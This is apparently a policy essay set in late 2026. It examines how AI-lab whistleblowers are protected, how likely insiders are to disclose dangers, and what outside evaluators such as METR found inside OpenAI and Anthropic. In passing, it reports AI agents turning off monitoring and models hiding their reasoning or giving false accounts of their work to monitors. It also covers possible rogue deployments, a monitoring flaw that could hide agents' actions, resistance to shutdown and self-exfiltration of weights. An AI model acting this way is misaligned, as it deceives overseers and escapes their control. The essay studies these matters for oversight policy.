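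In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the promise covered even facts that were already public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI quickly apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

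In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were still legal. They asked labs to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed.

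In July, whistleblowers complained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before talking to federal authorities and to give up the rewards the SEC pays informants. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such reports. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave the letter to reporters, and Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May.

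OpenAI changed its exit paperwork, but Bullock and Arnold point out that its promise did not change the law, so another lab could still write similar agreements. Speaking up can be risky even without such an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way her former colleagues may hesitate to object to the next launch.

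### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw his posts within two days.

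Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees there must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He therefore had no Anthropic shares to lose by damaging the company's reputation. But he revealed no particular model, test result or incident, so an official reading his posts would not have known which document to ask for. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to win would do later.

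Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply was probably better evidence than the resignation, because he still worked at the company and the problem was his job.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." But the House had one working week left before it recessed until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Unless the government has some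 power to suspend or restrict AI development, even the best-informed whistleblower can only hope to embarrass a lab into stopping. One pending bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### The Axios report of 24 November

Eleven weeks after Coxon's posts, Mills published an Axios article based on the accounts of more than two dozen unnamed sources. Mills described them as people familiar with the companies' internal debates and quoted sources inside and outside the companies, though the headline called them employees. They said many employees no longer believed the most capable internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

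Outsiders could compare some of these claims with what they already knew.

| Claim | Public evidence | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than released ones | The Riemann proof and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | Scores for both kinds of model on the same tests |
| Models are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests | The attack on Hugging Face; OpenAI agents that turned off monitoring | Which models, how often, and under what safeguards |
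| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write false explanations for monitors | OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its work | Transcripts from the models the sources meant |
| Executives may put profit before safety | The pauses and cancelled releases of 2026, which point the other way | How executives reached those decisions |

Much of the evidence in the middle column came from the companies themselves. The article added mostly information about people, showing that alarm was widespread among those close to the models and that both companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house. Two dozen sources are much stronger evidence than one, but less so if many were repeating what they had heard in the same meetings.

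An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, disputed that the unreleased models were more powerful.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Both are Democrats, whose party had just won majorities in the House and Senate but would not take control until January.

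By 1 December more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. Democrats also signalled that they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes all three developments but does not tie them to the Axios article, and Trahan's bill dates from July. None of the three gave officials power over a model that was running in November.

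It is unclear how long insiders had been worried. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator quoted by IBTimes UK, thought attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June, as they saw models become more capable and more persistent in internal tests. If he is right, the public heard about it 147 to 176 days later. However, this is only his impression of people he knew, and Coxon had already told the public about the private fears in September.

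### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 contains whistleblower protections as well as the reporting duties. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover the whole country. Since 2 August 2026, Europe's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill (not yet law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
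| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Acts that break EU rules or defeat their purpose |
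| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited cases |

SB 53 covers the narrowest group of people, though an early version would have included contractors and advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards. SB 53 forbids punishing the people it does cover, and it also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

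The federal bill would void any agreement to waive the rights it grants, including a clause that forces an employee into private arbitration. An employee who wins would get her job back, with twice her lost pay and compensation for her costs. She would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court only if the department had not decided within 180 days.

Senator Coons's office (2025) presented the bill as a response to companies knowing more about the harms of their products than regulators and the public do. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of it, according to Senator Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections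 For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Neither American text protects someone who talks to a reporter. Only anonymity protected the people who spoke to Axios, and Coxon's only protection was that he had already left. The EU directive does protect a whistleblower who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent. It also protects her if she has good reason to think the authorities would not deal with the problem or that reporting to them would expose her to retaliation.

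### A lawful but dangerous deployment

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers on which an unreleased model writes code for its own successor. She finds signs in the logs that the model is hiding its reasoning from the lab's monitors. The lab has assessed the risk, followed its published framework and decided to carry on, which is legal as far as anyone knows.

SB 53 does not require the engineer to show that the lab has broken the law, but it probably doesn't protect her, because her job is to keep computers running, not to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague on the safety team could report the same logs if he had reasonable cause to connect them to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The engineer would be left with California's older whistleblower statute, which covers only violations of the law, as Bullock and Arnold note.

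The federal bill would cover her, and it expressly mentions the "use" of AI as well as its deployment. She would have difficulty with the phrase about a failure to respond appropriately, because the lab could produce its risk assessment and say that it had responded. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They want Congress to delete it because it makes the employee prove both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate. The bill protects a reasonable belief even if it turns out to be wrong, but Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative harms. Her report could be considered speculative because a model that hides its reasoning has not yet hurt anyone.

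She would be better protected if she had found a security lapse, because the bill covers reports of any lapse that could let someone acquire an advanced AI system, by theft or other means, and she would not need to show a substantial danger or a poor response. If she saw signs in the logs that the model could copy its own weights to an outside server, she would be wise to report that first.

An engineer in the lab's Dublin office would depend on the AI Act for protection. If the Act does not apply to models that a company never sells, there may be no breach to report. But the directive requires only that she had reasonable grounds to believe that what she reported was true and within the directive's scope, so the dispute over internal deployment might help her. Her colleague in San Francisco could send the same information to the European Commission, but an Irish court could do little to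 get her job back if she were fired.

A fourth route may have opened at Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies whose disclosures concern securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The engineer could report a possible fraud on shareholders if Anthropic had told investors that its monitoring worked and the logs showed otherwise. But if the company had warned investors about the risk, she would have nothing to report under that law, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

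### How often employees expose wrongdoing, and how fast

Nobody knows how many AI employees have seen something dangerous and said nothing. Corporate fraud is the nearest well-studied comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

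These were frauds that somebody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients got new auditors and far more scrutiny. If the 17 per cent applies to that third, employees expose

⅓ × 17% ≈ 6%

of all large frauds. The two studies use different samples, so this is only a rough figure, but it is a sobering one for anybody who assumes that big secrets always get out.

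In the 1,921 fraud cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied for its 2024 report, the typical fraud had lasted 12 months before it was discovered. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, and employees gave 52 per cent of the tips, so employees exposed about 22 per cent of the cases. Most of these cases involved people cheating their own employer, who wanted to know about it. An AI employee who reports her employer can expect a less welcoming response, so the first pair of studies is the better guide to how often people speak out. Twelve months is also a long time in AI, more than three times the public's lag for Mythos Preview.

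Some differences between AI risk and fraud make employees more likely to speak out about AI. Many people joined the labs because they worry about AI, whereas few join a bank because they worry about fraud. Lab employees can usually find another job, and they know others who share their concerns, which is how 13 people came to sign one letter. Most also have no wrongdoing of their own to hide.

Financial rewards also encourage employees to speak out. An American law gives whistleblowers in health care a share of what the government recovers, and Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent in others. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. Grassley's bill forbids retaliation but offers no reward, which is the incentive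 with the best evidence behind it.

### From 1,000 people to 50

Labs can also reduce the chance of disclosure by telling fewer people. Let n be the number of people who know about a danger and q the chance that any one of them discloses it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one disclosure in a year is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

For illustration, q is assumed to be 0.2 per cent, or one person in 500. The three-month figures use n ÷ 4 instead of n.

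| People who know | Chance within three months | Chance within a year | Average wait for the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 86% | 6 months |
| 250 | 12% | 39% | 2 years |
| 50 | 2% | 10% | 10 years |

The middle row matches the size of the silo in *AI 2027*. At this rate, the chance that someone in the silo would speak within a month is about 4 per cent, so for a leak to happen as quickly as it does in the scenario, people would have to be much more alarmed than the table's rate implies. A group of 50 would be as likely to leak as a group of 1,000 only if each member were about 20 times as willing.

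The physicist David Robert Grimes built a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to show that huge conspiracies would soon be exposed. He used three exposed secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of faulty forensic evidence. He used the number of people involved and the years each secret lasted to estimate how likely a single person was to expose it. His main estimate is about 4 in a million per year, 1/500 of the rate in the table.

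With that estimate, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 0.4 per cent chance of leaking within a year, and one known to 50 people has a 0.02 per cent chance. The FBI case alone gives a rate of about 1 in 4,000, which raises those figures to 22 per cent and 1 per cent. The results of such models depend almost entirely on the rate, and three cases are too few to establish it. Grimes used only secrets that were eventually exposed, which pushes his estimate up. He also counted about 30,000 people for PRISM, roughly the agency's whole staff, which pushes it down. Far fewer people can have known about the programme. He deliberately chose a low rate to give conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret.

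Both models also give every employee the same chance of speaking out. Suppose instead that 10 of the 1,000 are worried and have a 10 per cent chance each of speaking out within a year, while the other 990 have a 0.1 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one disclosure is 87 per cent, almost the same as before. If the lab then cuts the group to 50, the chance falls to 44 per cent if five of the worried people remain and to 5 per cent if none do. OpenBrain's dismissal of its safety sympathisers would therefore make a disclosure much less likely, even if the size of its silo stayed the same.

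People don't decide independently, either. One resignation can persuade others to speak, or the company's reaction to it can frighten them into silence. After an alarming test, several people may go to a reporter in the same week. The formula also counts any disclosure as a success, even one as general as Coxon's.

### What insiders know and what they risk

Each member of a small group may also know less. If one team sees the model's hacking results, another its training data and a third its permissions, nobody may know enough to be worried. OpenAI had this problem by accident in the summer of 2026, when the employees who had noticed the agents' message board were not the ones running the response. Neither group could have told a journalist that an attack was coming.

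Employees who have all the information can still misread it. At Anthropic, some employees credited Mythos Preview with major discoveries that turned out to be smaller than they had thought. At OpenAI, the staff on call in June saw real warning signs and advised that the test could continue. An employee who depends on her salary and has only an ambiguous log file as evidence has good reason to wait for something clearer before speaking out. In a fast-moving lab, the model may have changed by the time she gets it.

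Equity gives her another reason to wait, because a public warning could now reduce the value of her shares and her colleagues'. On the morning of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK, although there is no evidence that the article caused the fall. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether a dismissed whistleblower can recover unvested shares. Double back pay may be small compensation for someone who expected most of her income in shares. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill does not protect foreign employees who could lose their visas along with their jobs, and that it leaves out researchers at independent testing organisations, who may see a lab's most worrying results without working for it.

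Loyalty can be a stronger reason for silence than money. Many employees believe that their own lab is more careful than its rivals, so a leak that slows it down could seem to help a worse one. Coxon argued that companies use this fear of OpenAI or China to excuse their own haste. But the fear has some basis, because a memo that describes how a model hides its reasoning may also describe how the lab trained it, and competitors could learn from it if it were published. This risk is a good reason to send technical details to an official in confidence, as the American texts encourage, and to give the public only the conclusion, but it doesn't justify telling nobody.

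The official then has to decide whether to believe the warning. Imagine 1,000 internal deployments, of which 50 are dangerous. Insiders report 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and, because the evidence is ambiguous, 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The agency receives 30 genuine warnings and 95 false alarms, so only 24 per cent of the warnings are genuine. If it stopped a lab's work after every warning, it would be wrong about three times out of four, and labs would soon have a strong case against the arrangement. If it ignored them all, it would miss 30 real dangers. To do better, its engineers would need to examine the model themselves, within days, on the lab's own computers.

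## Outside inspectors and voluntary disclosure: the promises of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could check an employee's warning on the lab's computers, but they would be private researchers with no official powers.

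### METR's team inside Anthropic

The first outside team at Anthropic was in place by 15 October, 33 days after the essay. Six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

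METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms give METR more freedom to publish than the labs first wanted. But the terms do not give any government agency a right to see what Anthropic removes.

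Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access that would let evaluators see more than SecureBio does and publish without approval.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though labs give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, because it has had a joint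 business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.
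- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

If the work began on the day of signing, Transluce would finish around 28 December and Apollo in mid-March 2027.

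OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, and the terms support this. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also agreed to less than METR had proposed, which was a broad survey of misalignment and an analysis of internal incidents.

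Apollo's terms contain a useful safeguard. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Employees may be too afraid to say much to outside evaluators, which would make a right to interview them much less useful. OpenAI fired three staff in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

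### What earlier access produced

METR had been seeing internal models and documents for months before Amodei's essay. In March 2026, for instance, it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). The terms of such projects varied widely.

| Work | What the evaluators saw | The lab's control over publication | Published |
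|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | The best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each lab approved the non-public evidence but could not edit the report | 19 May |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove information | 22 October |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Anthropic had a veto | 20 October |
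| Study of the pace of research at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Training data, scores of unreleased models, interviews with staff | Anthropic could remove anything non-public | 5 November |

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR found that AI agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge. Backlist's copy of METR's summary, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, notes that each lab also received a private report.

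Only two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring. In three weeks they found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary 72 days after the work ended. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Still, the test is good evidence that a small team with real access can find problems that a lab has missed.

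Giving inspectors deeper access can leave the public with less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. METR saw far more in the November study, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

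### Twice the pace, with most of the evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of research inside a frontier lab. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

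If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, it raises the overall pace to 1.8 times normal. By the formula for overall progress in *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier m would then satisfy

½ × m + ½ × 1 = 1.8

so m = 2.6, close to the 3 that the scenario gives for January 2027. The comparison is rough, because METR's baseline period already included some help from AI and its index favours tasks that are easy to check. Infobae also relays METR's warning that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even so, the scenario's assumption about pace looks much better than it did in April, when Anthropic put the effect of AI on overall progress at less than a factor of two.

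The public also learned about three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The news about Model 2 therefore came 97 to 127 days after its training ended. At twice the old pace of progress, a delay of three or four months leaves the public as far behind as a delay of six to eight months did before.

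Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, but METR got 1.9 times on Anthropic's index because it included these unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

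Outsiders cannot check much of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and increase the danger. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence out of a public report, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a regulator who can protect secrets.

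### Risk reports and the automation index

Readers of Anthropic's risk reports learn what the company has concluded and roughly why. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 report relied heavily on private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey had a small sample and coarse questions.

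METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable to the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public read this 113 days after that date. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already reached the "dramatic acceleration" described in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of where it stood against that policy.

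Anthropic's automation index is more up to date. On 17 September the company announced that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The August figure was at most seven weeks old when it was published. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot rate the work themselves because they do not have access to it. Researchers told METR that AI still mostly assisted them and rarely contributed on its own, so the 26 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as leading.

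Self-reported figures can also vary enormously. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because the staff had given their answers little thought.

### Pachocki's figures and the proposal for limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki published figures on OpenAI's pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* scores the company's models since GPT-3.5 on how well they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from training. If a model assigns probability p to the correct token, its loss on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity, L, is the average loss over the text, and e<sup>−L</sup> is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens.

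| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki argues that surprising abilities have appeared as this number fell, even though the differences look small. He does not know which abilities will come next and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

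OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that labs agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

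The essay shows outsiders how quickly OpenAI's pretraining has improved, including for a model it has not released. The mathematics model's score came about two months after OpenAI announced the model's first famous result. The public cannot reproduce any of the scores, because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. But with OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An auditor given the same access could presumably check OpenAI's scores.

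Labs that divide text into tokens differently cannot directly compare their models' scores, which measure loss per token. Suppose one lab splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model has a total loss of 800, for a score of 0.80. Another lab splits the same text into 800 tokens, and its model also has a total loss of 800. The second model scores 1.00 and looks much worse, although it predicts the text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which solves this problem if the labs also agree on a text.

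A limit on perplexity would have a bigger loophole, because a lab could respect it and still build a much more dangerous system. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. OpenAI made most of that progress after pretraining, especially by teaching models to reason. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity.

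### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's sale of shares gave it a legal reason to disclose risks. A company that offers shares to the American public has to describe the main risks of investing, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed in late October covered risks.

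In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist being shut down. It acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). In an earlier, confidential draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation" on judging their safety, and that some abilities might come to light only after a serious incident (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

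These warnings are frank, but the ones quoted in the press are about models in general. An official could learn more about Models 2, 3 and 4 from METR's redacted study.

Under a test that the US Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material in securities law if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Suppose an unreleased model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage to other companies, and the lab would have to pay a tenth of it. The expected damage is $100 million, but the expected cost to shareholders is $10 million, or 0.001 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company, which an investor could reasonably ignore. A chip shortage that delays a popular product could matter far more to investors, even though it endangers nobody. Anthropic's prospectus likewise treats safety incidents as a risk to the company, warning that they "could adversely affect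 our business".

Selling shares can also discourage disclosure. After Pachocki's essay, several people called on Anthropic to publish equivalent figures. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to, because rules on communication after a share sale applied until 14 December and investors could ask why the prospectus had left the figures out. Microsoft, which has been listed for decades, published its score, so any obstacle may have been temporary.

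### Nuclear inspectors and AI evaluators

The resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules require a plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. METR's access at Anthropic sounds very similar but has a different legal basis.

| | Resident inspector at a nuclear plant | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
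| Right of entry | Federal rules | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Independence | Government employee, assigned by the regulator | Unpaid by Anthropic, but chosen by it |
| Power to stop work | The Commission can order a shutdown | None |

Suppose an inspector at a plant and an evaluator at a lab each discover that somebody has turned off important alarms, and each takes 5 days to confirm it. The inspector tells the Commission, which orders a shutdown 2 days later, on day 7. The evaluator tells the lab, which may fix the problem that afternoon. But if the lab disagrees, the evaluator can only publish. METR's November study appeared 7 days after its fieldwork ended, so the public might hear on day 12. If an agency then needed 25 days to issue an order, as in the earlier power-grid example, the lab would have to stop on day 37, provided that any agency had the authority to order it.

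Nuclear inspectors also have clearer standards to apply. A plant's licence specifies which equipment must work and when the operator has to shut the reactor down. AI evaluators have no equivalent, and Pachocki's proposal is at best a first attempt at one. They also lack the legal power to block or withdraw dangerous models. In June, Amodei called for a government agency that would have that power, The Decoder reported.

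### Leaks, dependence and six people

Labs fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. OpenAI addressed this in its summer pilot by accompanying the evaluators on site and keeping their devices on the premises. These precautions are sensible, but employees may speak less openly in front of an escort. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, which would reduce that problem without letting documents out of the building.

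Evaluators may also go easy on a company they depend on. METR's refusal of payment helps, but a lab can still decline to invite it back. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which raises doubts about Goodfire's independence, although Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is that evaluators need someone to pay for their work. Nuclear regulation offers one answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but it assigns the inspectors itself.

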